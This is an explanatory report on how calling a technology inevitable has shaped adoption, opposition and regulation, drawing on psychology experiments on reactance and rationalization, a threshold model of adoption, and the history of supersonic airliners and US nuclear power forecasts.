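# Calling a technology inevitable: how the claim has affected adoption, opposition and regulation, from nuclear power to AGI

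## What it means to call a technology inevitable

An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology will arrive, or come into general use, whatever people choose to do. Scientists, executives, journalists and politicians have made such claims about nuclear power, genetic engineering, the internet, genetically modified crops and, most recently, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Promoters make most of these claims, though opponents who expect a disaster sometimes make them too. People may act on these claims. An investor who thinks a technology is certain may invest early, a legislator may decide that a ban is pointless, and a citizen may stop objecting or object more strongly.

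Calling a technology inevitable differs from hyping it, which means exaggerating how well it will work or how much it will earn. A company can hype a product that it knows customers may refuse, and a person can call a technology inevitable while dreading it. A claim of inevitability also differs from an ordinary forecast, such as that half of new cars will probably be electric by a certain year if subsidies last. That forecast includes a likelihood and a condition, and someone who dislikes the prospect can try to change the condition. The researcher danah boyd (2024) recommends this way of thinking in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*. She argues that a new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, and that a person can reject certainty without believing that anything might happen.

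Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. It is a theory about history in general, whereas an inevitability claim concerns one technology, and many people make such claims without holding the theory. boyd uses "deterministic" mainly for statements about consequences, such as that social media will connect the world, or that it will destroy democracy. She observes that critics of technology talk this way as readily as enthusiasts, and that funders reward both. Predictions about consequences need their own evidence, because they can be wrong even when the technology arrives when expected.

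### The forms the claim takes

The bluntest version of the claim is that nobody can stop the technology. Brian Martin, a scholar of science, technology and society, collected examples from 1969 to 1977, including the physicist Edward Teller's 1970 assurance that "Progress cannot be and will not be stopped." Teller was defending Plowshare, an American plan to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosives. The government ended the program in 1977, and no canals had been dug.

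Other speakers say there is no alternative and advise the public to adapt. *Prophets of Inevitability*, a 1998 MIT Technology Review column criticizing such claims, reports that the economist Lester Thurow compared technological change to a tectonic force that people must obey and can never master.

The race argument, common in AI, is that one side must build a technology because a rival will otherwise build it first. The summary of *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with the director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, describes companies and countries that fear the technology but develop it anyway, because they expect less careful developers to build it at about the same time. People who make this argument accept that they have a choice but deny that it would change the outcome.

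Finally, people say that the technology is already here. A 1990s Forbes article on electronic tracking, quoted in the MIT Technology Review column, concluded that "the damned thing is practically here." Sometimes those who make this claim also have the power to make it true. *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, an essay in The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and culture, cites two universities. Ohio State required students to use AI, and Purdue made competence in AI a condition of graduating. Students there encounter AI everywhere only because administrators decided on it.

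### The argument underneath

Most of these forms rest on one short argument:

1. It is possible to build the technology.
2. Someone will gain by building it.
3. Nobody can restrain everyone who might build it.
4. So somebody will build it.

When a claim of inevitability matters, it is often unclear whether the technology is even possible. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have made a working one with the materials then available. Bell Laboratories discovered his patent when it went to file its own in 1948, as Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Even certainty that a technology is possible does little to show that it is inevitable, because far more things are possible than anyone will ever make. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that new technologies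 largely combine older ones, and that inventors have searched the enormous number of possible combinations haphazardly.

The gain from a technology depends on prices, laws and beliefs, all of which people can change. Martin notes that plant breeders put great effort into tomatoes hard enough for mechanical pickers and almost none into more nutritious ones, because the interests of agribusiness stimulated far more research than those of consumers. Mechanised sawmills would have been profitable in England, but investors ignored them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes this case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or gave up.

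The premise about restraint confuses the claim that no authority can compel everyone with the claim that somebody will always go ahead. The first can be true even if the second is false. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and states abandoned most of them without a world government forcing them to. Human cloning has also not been used as many people expected, although the technique is known. When only a handful of organisations can afford a technology, each may drop it for its own reasons, such as cost, a treaty, or a dispute within a ministry.

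Maas does not think restraint is always so easy. He finds that it has been easier where development took a long time with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, where a single institution owned the work, or where the public disliked the idea. He judges these conditions weaker or absent for AI. The premise is a good approximation for some technologies and a poor one for others, so anyone who relies on it has to show which kind they are discussing.

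The conclusion also lacks a date. If the chance that somebody builds the technology is p every year, the chance that nobody has built it after n years is (1 − p)^n. Clancy uses this formula in *How common is independent discovery?* to examine whether someone else would make a discovery if its discoverer had dropped it. At 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, it is 59 percent after five years, 12 percent after twenty and about 0.5 percent after fifty. The same estimate can therefore make a technology almost certain to arrive eventually without making it likely to arrive soon. The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. A law, a scandal or a cheaper rival can lower it, and if it falls fast enough, the technology may never arrive.

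### Discovery, first use and widespread use

Much disagreement about whether a technology is inevitable arises because people mean different things by the claim. A speaker may mean that someone will make the discovery, that someone will use the technology once, that most people will use it, or that a particular version will be on sale by a particular year. Each is harder to guarantee than the one before. Martin argues that public disputes nearly always concern widespread use. He names supersonic airliners among the technologies whose supporters said that nobody could stop their development.

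The history of the supersonic airliner shows clearly how these meanings differ. A piloted aircraft first flew faster than sound in level flight in 1947, and after that no parliament could have suppressed the knowledge. First use came with the Soviet Tu-144, which flew in 1968, and the British-French Concorde, which flew in 1969 and began carrying paying passengers in January 1976. Supersonic airliners never came into widespread use. The manufacturers built twenty Concordes, of which fourteen entered regular airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, which retired them in 2003.

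President Kennedy announced a programme to build an American supersonic airliner in 1963, and its backers warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would otherwise take the market. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, and the aircraft never flew. The backers were right that the rivals would build their aircraft, but the mass market that America was supposed to lose did not exist.

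No airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since 2003. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 and plans an airliner, so people who believe supersonic passenger travel is inevitable can still say, perhaps correctly, that it is only late. But a claim that people can still defend unchanged after more than fifty years of delay was of little use to the members of Congress who had to vote on a budget in 1971.

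### The case for believing some of the claims

Independent inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time, which suggests that no one of them was necessary. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), a study of patent law, Mark Lemley builds on their list and offers reasons for the pattern. Sometimes a new demand becomes apparent to everyone at once, or a component suddenly becomes cheap. Invention also proceeds by small steps, so inventors who have reached the same point are likely to attempt the same next step, and physics limits which solutions work.

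Lists of simultaneous inventions don't show how common they are, so Potter tried to measure their frequency. He looked for plausibly independent efforts at about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found them for 105, counting serious attempts and workable descriptions, and for 72 he found more than one success or near-success. Clancy gets much lower figures for ordinary research. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every protein model, more than one team independently modeled about 2.9 percent of proteins. The two results are consistent if important problems attract more researchers, and Clancy's biological evidence suggests that they do. He concludes that the main advances in knowledge are robust to the loss of any one discoverer, but that smaller advances are not.

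This is good evidence about discovery but much weaker evidence about use, because Potter started from a list of inventions that had already changed the world. Such a list leaves out inventions that several teams built and the public then ignored. The supersonic airliner was also a case of multiple invention. Three programmes on two continents pursued it, watching one another closely, but the duplicated effort did not attract passengers.

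Dafoe explains why societies adopt what they have discovered, which the evidence on invention does not. He was responding to a long dispute among scholars. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force with something like a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied archives and workshops and found people with interests making decisions, and many designs competing before one prevailed. By the time Dafoe was a doctoral student, "technological determinism" had become a label scholars gave their opponents. He thought the constructivists were right about the details but had not explained the large patterns.

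His explanation is competition. Nobody is forced to use a new capability, but a state or company that does may become richer or better armed, and those that refuse must then imitate it, submit or shrink. In 1853 American steam warships sailed into Tokyo Bay and confronted a government that had limited technology for centuries. Within fifteen years the Meiji Restoration had begun and Japan was racing to industrialise. On this account individuals make real choices, but over many decades, competition among many rival states determines which choices last. In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad make the related argument that national leaders speed up adoption when they fear attack or coercion by other countries.

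The mechanism applies only to technologies that give their adopters a decisive advantage, and a faster flight to New York gave no such advantage. It is also stronger when rivalry is intense, as Milner and Solstad's argument implies, and governments can affect how intense rivalry is. Dafoe himself holds that people can influence how a technology develops, who builds it and what they use it for first. Some critics say that talk of inevitable AGI robs citizens of their power. Dafoe replies that campaigners with a naive picture of what is possible will waste their effort where competitors push back just as hard. The warning is fair, but he is an executive at a company that is building the technology, which is a reason to ask for evidence in each case that the counter-pressure exists.

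### What hindsight hides

Historians reply that the record is biased towards technologies that succeeded. Thomas Misa, a historian of technology quoted in The Convivial Society, argues that people see only the results of past choices and wrongly assume that no other path led to the present. Maas gives examples of other paths: nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, French hovertrains, and OGAS, a Soviet computer network that a committee refused to fund. Many people at the time expected these technologies, but few remember them now, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas applies the point to the distant past, where wooden towers burned down, leaving the stone ones to become "history".

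A determinist can answer that the abandoned technologies were bad ones. Often this is true, and Maas concedes that motives are hard to establish and that some projects were abandoned because they seemed unworkable or too expensive. But the answer is circular if the only evidence that a technology was never viable is that nobody continued it. "Every viable technology gets built" is then true by definition and has no predictive value.

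Maas and Dafoe disagree about how much early choices mattered to the decline of the electric car. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to taste: buyers found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Dafoe suspects that scholars overstate such stories, and that costs and benefits would have led to much the same outcome whatever people had chosen early on. Their disagreement depends on whether decades of investment could have made batteries good enough much sooner, which can't be tested. Clancy takes a position between them. He argues that an early lead, often won by luck, attracts more money and research, which extend the lead. Policy can therefore have a large influence over timing, sequence and details, though he still expects the major technologies to appear in some form.

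### Who uses the claim, and for what

Calling a technology inevitable can affect what people do whether or not the claim is true. Paul Leonardi, who studies how organisations take up new technology, uses the phrase "discourse of inevitability" for talk that makes an open outcome look settled. He argues that the relation between a technology and its users is indeterminate, because they can take it up in many ways or refuse it. Deterministic talk hides this, so powerful people in a multinational corporation can use it to get the outcome they want while others lose their say. If a manager announced that new software was "the future of the industry", for example, discussion would shift from whether to buy it to how fast the staff could learn it, and an engineer with a sound objection would look like someone who had failed to keep up.

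Martin saw the same pattern in national politics. He wrote that people almost always invoked inevitability for projects that had large government or business backers and faced opposition from citizens' movements. He also asked why anyone bothered to tell the public that resistance was futile if nobody could stop these technologies. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because those who believe it no longer feel responsible for what they build.

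None of this shows that a given claim of inevitability is false. An engineer may sincerely make the same claim that a salesman makes cynically, and the salesman may be right. Less powerful people make such claims too. boyd describes opponents of AI who answer the companies' confident projections with dark ones of their own, to mobilise people while there is still time.

### Why the effects are hard to prove

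Critics often go further and say that the claim makes itself true. The MIT Technology Review column warned of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, so nobody resists and the trend continues. This is plausible, since psychologists have found that people sometimes come to like what they believe is certain. But they have also found that people sometimes resist harder when they feel they are losing a freedom, so the claim could backfire. It is much harder to show that the claim changed what happened to a whole technology.

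The main difficulty in judging whether the claim affects adoption is that people make it most loudly about technologies that have already received investment. A government that has spent billions on a reactor or an airliner has both a reason to call it inevitable and the means to push it through. If the technology then spreads, the investment may have caused both the claim and the adoption. The bias can also run the other way, because promoters facing a revolt may insist on inevitability precisely when they are losing.

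Other things also change at the same time. Before the American vote of 1971, campaigners had protested about sonic booms and airport noise, and economists had doubted that the aircraft would ever be profitable. Concorde then faced a jump in the price of oil and an American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, both in 1973, a crash near Paris that killed 113 people in 2000, and a slump in air travel after the attacks of September 2001. Anyone who claims that overconfident promotion doomed the supersonic airliner, or kept it alive longer than it deserved, has to separate the effect of promotion from the effects of these other factors.

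Evidence that a claim of inevitability had an effect is stronger if the claim came before the investment, if officials cited it in explaining a decision, or if it is possible to compare two countries that had the same technology but different promoters and institutions. Such comparisons still leave doubts, because countries differ in many ways at once.

In this report, adoption means how quickly and widely people and organisations take up a technology. Opposition covers protests, lawsuits, boycotts and quiet refusal. Some of it may be backlash, which is resistance to the way promoters push or impose a technology rather than to the technology itself. Regulation includes laws, licences and moratoria (temporary halts to research, construction or approval), as well as a government's decision to leave an industry alone.

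Calling a technology inevitable can encourage or discourage adoption, opposition and regulation, and the effect on regulation is especially hard to predict. A legislator who believes a technology is coming regardless may conclude that rules are futile, or that they are urgent. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary examines an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders treated the transformation of society by AI as something everybody accepts. From that premise, which many executives would share, Sanders demanded a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich.

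## What experiments show about people who are told a change is certain

People who learn that an unwelcome change is coming may resist it or come to accept it, and social psychologists have a theory for each response. Reactance means valuing a freedom more, and trying harder to keep or regain it, when someone threatens it or takes it away. Rationalization means coming to like, or mind less, an outcome that one believes is certain. For decades researchers studied the two separately, which left it unclear how people would respond when a government or company announces that something will definitely happen.

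### Wanting what is forbidden

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes one of his early experiments, in which participants were to receive a record as a gift. They rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it.

In a case outside the laboratory, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned laundry detergents containing phosphates in 1972. The ban was already in force, but anyone with a car could get round it. Residents smuggled the detergent in from neighbouring counties or stocked up on it. They also rated phosphate detergent as better at cleaning clothes than people in Tampa, the comparison city, did, according to *Counterfinality*, a paper on means that serve one goal at the expense of another.

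Reactance weakens when resistance looks hopeless. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, link this to Brehm's later work on effort. People try harder as a valued act becomes more difficult, but stop once they think it is impossible. Schumpe and Leander add that after more than fifty years of research, psychologists still have no general model of how reactance arises. Researchers have also had trouble measuring it, and mostly record anger and counterarguments instead.

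### Liking what is likely

In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). The survey opened with a forecast attributed to a group of experts said to have predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. Depending on the version, the forecast was that Al Gore or George W. Bush would win by eight or four points, or that the two would tie. Respondents then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

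Republicans liked both Bush and Gore better the more likely each man's victory looked. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell. They also liked Bush more as his chances rose, but this effect was only marginally significant (p = .07). If the forecast had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 7% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. Independents and undecided voters showed no reliable change.

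People who see a forecast of a comfortable win also learn that most voters prefer the candidate, which might persuade some of them. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which the decision did not depend on popularity. They told 203 Stanford students that the trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was an increase for some students and a cut for others, and was either very large or small. Students minded a large increase less when they were told it was more likely, and valued a large cut less when they were told it was less likely. Small changes produced neither effect, so people seem to rationalize only what matters to them.

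Nobody in the tuition study was told that anything was certain, and students' beliefs only partly followed the stated odds. Kay and colleagues checked this with another 183 students. On a nine-point scale of likelihood, average belief was 4.3 among those who read that the odds were 20 percent, 4.6 among those who read 50 percent and 6.0 among those who read 80 percent. Students also found a tuition increase much more believable than a cut.

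### A certain law and a likely one

Laurin and colleagues suspected that research on rationalization and research on reactance disagreed because of differences in certainty. Most rationalization experiments concerned things that had happened or were sure to happen, while most reactance experiments left people a way around the restriction. For example, a person who cannot have a record as a gift can still buy it.

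In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Some of the others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, and that they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

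Students who thought the law was certain were more favourable to it than the control group (standardized coefficient β = 0.26, where zero means no difference; p = .04). Students who thought the law was only likely were less favourable than the control group (β = −0.18), though this result narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .06). Both effects came from students who drove often, among whom they were larger and almost equal in size (β = 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the likely one, both p = .02). Infrequent drivers showed neither effect, so the study's evidence for resistance rests on the frequent drivers.

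Another possible explanation is that students assumed a law with no opposition was good and a law that officials could still reject was worse. To test this, Laurin and colleagues assigned 258 American adults to eight conditions. All of them read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and the control groups read nothing else. The others also read that the government would ban it, and were told that the ban was certain, that officials had a small chance of voting it down, or that they had a reasonable chance of doing so. Half the participants read about the United States and half about India. The Indian version contained the same hints about the law's merits but described a ban that wouldn't restrict the participants.

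Certainty made no significant difference to people who read about India. Among those who read about the United States, people who thought the ban was certain attached less importance to using a phone while driving than the control group did (p = .02), while those who thought it very likely (p = .04) or somewhat likely (p = .001) attached more. The effects of the two likely bans did not differ significantly, so even a small chance that the ban would not happen was enough to produce resistance. The interaction between certainty and country was highly significant (F(3, 250) = 8.24, p < .001). Leaving aside the separate effects of certainty and country, it accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in people's answers, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect.

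These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition study, where acceptance rose as the odds went from 20 to 80 percent, well short of certainty. One possible reason is that a speed limit or a phone ban forbids something people do, while a fee increase or an election result only changes their circumstances. The comparison groups also differed. Kay and colleagues compared higher odds with lower ones and had no group that was told nothing about fees, so they could not tell whether the announcement itself had annoyed everybody.

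Schade and Baum (2007), in *Reactance or acceptance?*, tested the two theories against each other on 140 German car drivers by varying how likely a motorway toll seemed. Drivers who were convinced the toll was coming viewed it more favourably than those who were less convinced. This fits the idea that bans provoke more resistance than prices, since a toll makes people pay for driving without prohibiting it, although some drivers surely see a toll as a loss of freedom too.

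### When the change arrives

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin later studied three real changes that people already expected, to see whether attitudes would shift again on the day each one took effect.

San Francisco restricted the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before and 50 during the following week, and the later group was more positive about the ban, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. In 2015 Ontario banned smoking in public parks and on bar and restaurant patios. Laurin surveyed 127 smokers two days before the ban and another 121 two days after it. All had earlier reported how much they smoked in those places. Those surveyed before the ban gave the same figure again, but those surveyed afterwards gave a lower one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading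 Congestion Pricing?* The later group may have adjusted their memories to make the ban seem less of a loss.

The largest of the three studies followed 621 Americans through the weeks before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Once he took office, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and who disliked his performance at the inauguration. The study is better evidence than the San Francisco survey, which compared small groups of different people.

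Everyone had known since November that Trump would become president, so knowing in advance had not produced all of the adjustment. Laurin attributes the rest to a sense that the change has become real. Announcing a technology years in advance may therefore increase acceptance much less than its arrival would.

People may also become more favourable because a change turns out better than they feared. This is the usual explanation for why attitudes to Stockholm's congestion charges improved after the charges began, but it cannot be the whole reason, because *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* reports that residents' beliefs about the effects of the charges had changed only a little. And when a Norwegian congestion charge cut delays substantially, overall public support did not rise. Such before-and-after studies also leave out schemes that opponents blocked, such as Edinburgh's.

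### How far to trust the findings

The 2012 experiments had about 25 people per condition in the speed-limit study and about 32 in the phone study. They measured what people said right after reading a short text, not whether they later protested or complied. Laurin and colleagues doubt that certainty would lead people to accept a sudden or abhorrent change, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. They also point out that perceived certainty may matter more than actual certainty.

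FORRT's *Psychological Science*, a register of attempts to repeat findings from that journal, lists no direct replication of the 2012 study by Laurin and colleagues. It lists thirteen other papers that the journal published that year, with one successful replication, eight failures and four mixed results. Researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt, so these figures do not show how likely the 2012 study is to replicate. FORRT notes in its *FLoRA Replication Atlas* that a missing record does not mean a finding failed.

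To explain rationalization, Kay and colleagues drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to reduce conflict with what they have done. In a classic test of the theory, researchers get people to argue against their own opinion and then measure whether the opinion changes. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat this test, discussed in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), did not find the effect. This result weakens the research on laws that are certain to take effect only indirectly, because someone waiting for a new speed limit has done nothing that needs justifying.

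An Austrian experiment comes closer to a test of the 2012 result. Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019), in *Turning Restriction Into Change*, told 109 students about a programme to make their university greener. Some could volunteer, some had to take part, and some had to take part for a six-month trial that the university would then review. Neither kind of compulsion changed the average rating of the tasks, such as collecting rubbish. Compulsion raised the ratings of students with strong environmental attitudes and lowered those of students with weak ones, and it made little difference whether the requirement was permanent or on trial. The comparison isn't exact, since every student also watched a film about polluted oceans before rating the tasks. But the small effect of making the requirement permanent is a reason to treat the 2012 finding about certainty with caution.

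Larger studies of reactance address other questions. Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021), in *Reactance revisited*, surveyed 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans about COVID-19 vaccination, comparing compulsory vaccination with a shortage of vaccine.

### What this predicts for technologies

If the 2012 result holds for technologies, a claim of inevitability should calm people who believe it and provoke people who can see that others are contesting it. When an executive calls a technology certain, the public can also see lawsuits, refusals by other cities and bills before parliament, unlike the students who read that a law would definitely take effect. Once people know they might be able to avoid the technology, a promoter who insists harder may only draw attention to what they stand to lose.

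Laurin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the uprisings then under way in the Middle East. They suggested that citizens may put up with a regime that seems permanent and turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall. One cancelled reactor or one country's ban on a crop might likewise do much to revive opposition elsewhere.

Real policies are seldom as certain as the ones in the experiments. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues dropped the permanent requirement from their next study partly because protests and new governments can change a law. For example, the Association for Psychological Science expected New York's congestion charge to begin in 2021 and drivers to view it more favorably afterwards, but the governor suspended it in 2024 and it began only in January 2025. Technologies are usually less certain still, because no vote settles whether one will come into use and people can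 often decline to buy it.

People cannot always avoid a technology's effects, however. A person can choose not to own a robot and still lose a job to one, or live beside a power station they never wanted. Only frequent drivers reacted to the speed limit, so a claim of inevitability should mainly affect people who expect the technology to affect them personally. Their responses may also depend on how it affects them. For someone who must use a new system at work, the change is something like a ban on the old way of working, and reactance is a real possibility. The tuition study may be a better guide to how people respond when they only expect prices or jobs to change, and even a half-believed claim could make that prospect more tolerable. These predictions all come from studies of laws, prices, elections and student chores, though researchers have since run experiments on attitudes to AI.

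### Forecasts that help make themselves true

Whether people accept a technology does not determine whether they buy it, since people can buy a technology they resent. A forecast may also affect sales by changing what buyers and investors expect of one another. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton illustrated the self-fulfilling prophecy with a sound bank that fails because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money.

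Scholars in the sociology of expectations study how promises about future technologies influence the people who hear them. One of them, Harro van Lente, observed that a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers promise a capability to win money and staff. If funders and competitors accept the promise, they begin to plan around it, and the engineers have to deliver.

Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that helped to make itself accurate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the period to two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers eventually wrote the trend into shared roadmaps, and each company aimed to reach the next step on time because it expected its rivals to do so. The forecast would still have failed if physics had ruled out smaller transistors or customers had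 stopped paying for faster chips.

Expectations have the most influence when a technology's value to each user depends on how many others use it. A fax machine, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that such a market can have several possible outcomes, each of which would match what buyers had expected.

Suppose 100 firms are deciding whether to adopt a new system. Ten will adopt it regardless, sixty will adopt it if they expect at least 40 percent of firms to do so, and the remaining thirty will adopt it only if they expect at least 90 percent. If all the firms expect 10 percent adoption, only the first ten adopt. If they all expect 70 percent, the sixty join and 70 firms adopt. If they all expect 100 percent, every firm adopts. Each forecast comes true, although the firms and the technology are the same.

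The example so far assumes that no firm minds hearing the forecast. Now suppose that some of the sixty find the claim so high-handed that they refuse to adopt, whatever they expect others to do. If 25 refuse, 45 firms adopt, which is fewer than predicted but still above 40 percent, so the others have no reason to drop out. If 35 refuse, only 35 firms adopt at first. The 25 willing firms of the sixty then see that adoption is below 40 percent and drop out, leaving the original ten.

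| Adoption that firms expect | Firms that refuse out of resentment | Adopters at first | Adopters in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 70% | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 70% | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| 100% | 35 | 65 | 10 |

The last row shows what happens if promoters persuade the firms that everybody will adopt. The 30 most cautious firms join at first, which brings the total to 65 even though 35 have refused, and for a while the promoters would seem mostly right. The cautious firms leave when they see that adoption is below 90 percent. That reduces the total to 35, and the 25 willing firms then leave as well.

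The market can have 30 refusals and still have 40 adopters, but one more refusal cuts that to ten. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter found the same sensitivity in a model of riots, where each person joins once a certain number of others have. Changing that number for one person could reduce a riot of a hundred people to one person breaking a window. Two towns with nearly identical inhabitants could therefore behave very differently, and so could two similar countries deciding on the same technology.

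The collapse depends on firms being able to withdraw. If they have already paid for the system and retrained their staff, the 25 willing firms may stay even when fewer others join than they had hoped. The example also assumes that firms refuse out of resentment. The experiments measured annoyance in individuals, and a firm that expects to profit may ignore its manager's irritation, though it may find it harder to ignore employees who won't use the system or customers who go elsewhere. For a product whose value does not depend on other users, such as a painkiller, a forecast of wide adoption does much less to bring it about.

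In a real market nobody knows the thresholds. An economist who counted 70 adopters could not tell from the total whether 60 of them bought the system because of the forecast or would have bought it anyway. She would need evidence of what the firms expected before they bought it.

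## Nuclear power: official forecasts, protest and cancelled reactors since 1954

American electric utilities forecast demand years ahead and published the results, so there is good evidence of what they expected when they bought nuclear reactors. Officials in West Germany and France relied on similar forecasts when they argued that their countries had no alternative to nuclear power. The three countries ended up with very different nuclear industries, which makes it possible to compare the effects of similar claims.

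### From promises to plans

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both promoting and regulating the new industry. That September the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of the industry later said he had meant nuclear fusion, which the AEC was studying in secret, but Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. Strauss had also said that he was speaking for himself, since a serious government body should not make predictions. The power companies disliked the phrase. Fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, and the trade magazine Electrical World called the promise a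 "delusion" that would make it harder to explain what electricity cost.

Other predictions were more sober and partly correct. According to Lanouette (1985), a history of the American programme, Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, said in 1946 that large central power stations would be operating within 20 or 30 years. Such stations were operating by then, but the smaller plants he expected to run on their plutonium never became common.

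Utilities began buying reactors in large numbers only when manufacturers made them look cheap. General Electric sold a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price in 1963, and Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost money on these contracts, but the sales convinced utilities that nuclear power was a commercial product. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994).

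The AEC raised its forecasts as reactor orders came in. The table gives the forecasts in gigawatts (GW). A large reactor produces slightly more than one gigawatt.

| Year of AEC forecast | Forecast for | Nuclear capacity forecast | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 GW | 52 GW |
| 1967 | 1980 | about 150 GW | 52 GW |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825 to 1,500 GW | 98 GW |

The first forecast was too low, and the last was at least eight times too high. Even the last forecast's lower figure exceeded the combined capacity of all American power stations in 1982, which was 580 GW. By 1972 the AEC's forecasters were extrapolating from a boom less than ten years old.

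Officials then based other plans on these numbers. They reasoned that a thousand reactors would use up the cheap uranium, so the country would need breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume. President Nixon made the breeder a national priority in 1971. The uranium shortage had still not appeared by 1983, when Congress ended funding for the demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee.

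It is hard to tell how much the AEC's forecasts added to the boom. The manufacturers' prices would have attracted buyers anyway, and utilities made their own projections of demand. But the AEC and the utilities both assumed that electricity use would keep growing as it had since the war, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

### Building for demand that never came

A large reactor could take ten years to plan and build, so a utility had to order it long before anyone needed the electricity. In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand by extending the past trend, without allowing for changes in the economy or in the price of electricity. This account comes from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984).

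Electricity demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double in about ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.6 percent a year, and doubling at that rate takes 27 years. Suppose a utility's customers needed 10 GW in 1973, and it planned for them to need 19.9 GW ten years later. At the slower rate they would need only 12.9 GW, and the utility would have ordered about seven large power stations too many.

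The utilities lowered their forecasts year after year but kept treating the slowdown as temporary. Meanwhile, plants they had already begun came into service, and the utilities' spare capacity at times of peak demand rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to a high of about 37 percent.

The utilities' own building programmes also reduced demand. Electricity prices had fallen for twenty years after allowing for inflation, but between 1970 and 1982 they rose by about 4 percent a year. Much of the rise came from more expensive fuel, but customers also had to pay for the new plants, and the higher prices encouraged them to use less electricity. Building to meet the forecast therefore made it a little less likely to come true, the opposite of what happened with Moore's law.

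Reactors became much more expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter uses figures compiled by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, which are in 1982 dollars and exclude interest. A typical plant finished in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity, and one finished in 1978 cost $1,020. The median plant still under construction in 1983 was likely to cost $1,725. Coal plants had also become more expensive, but by less, and they took about half as long to build. Komanoff argued that regulators had tightened safety standards as the number of reactors grew, to stop the total risk from growing with it, which would mean that the boom in reactor building helped cause the rise in costs that ended it.

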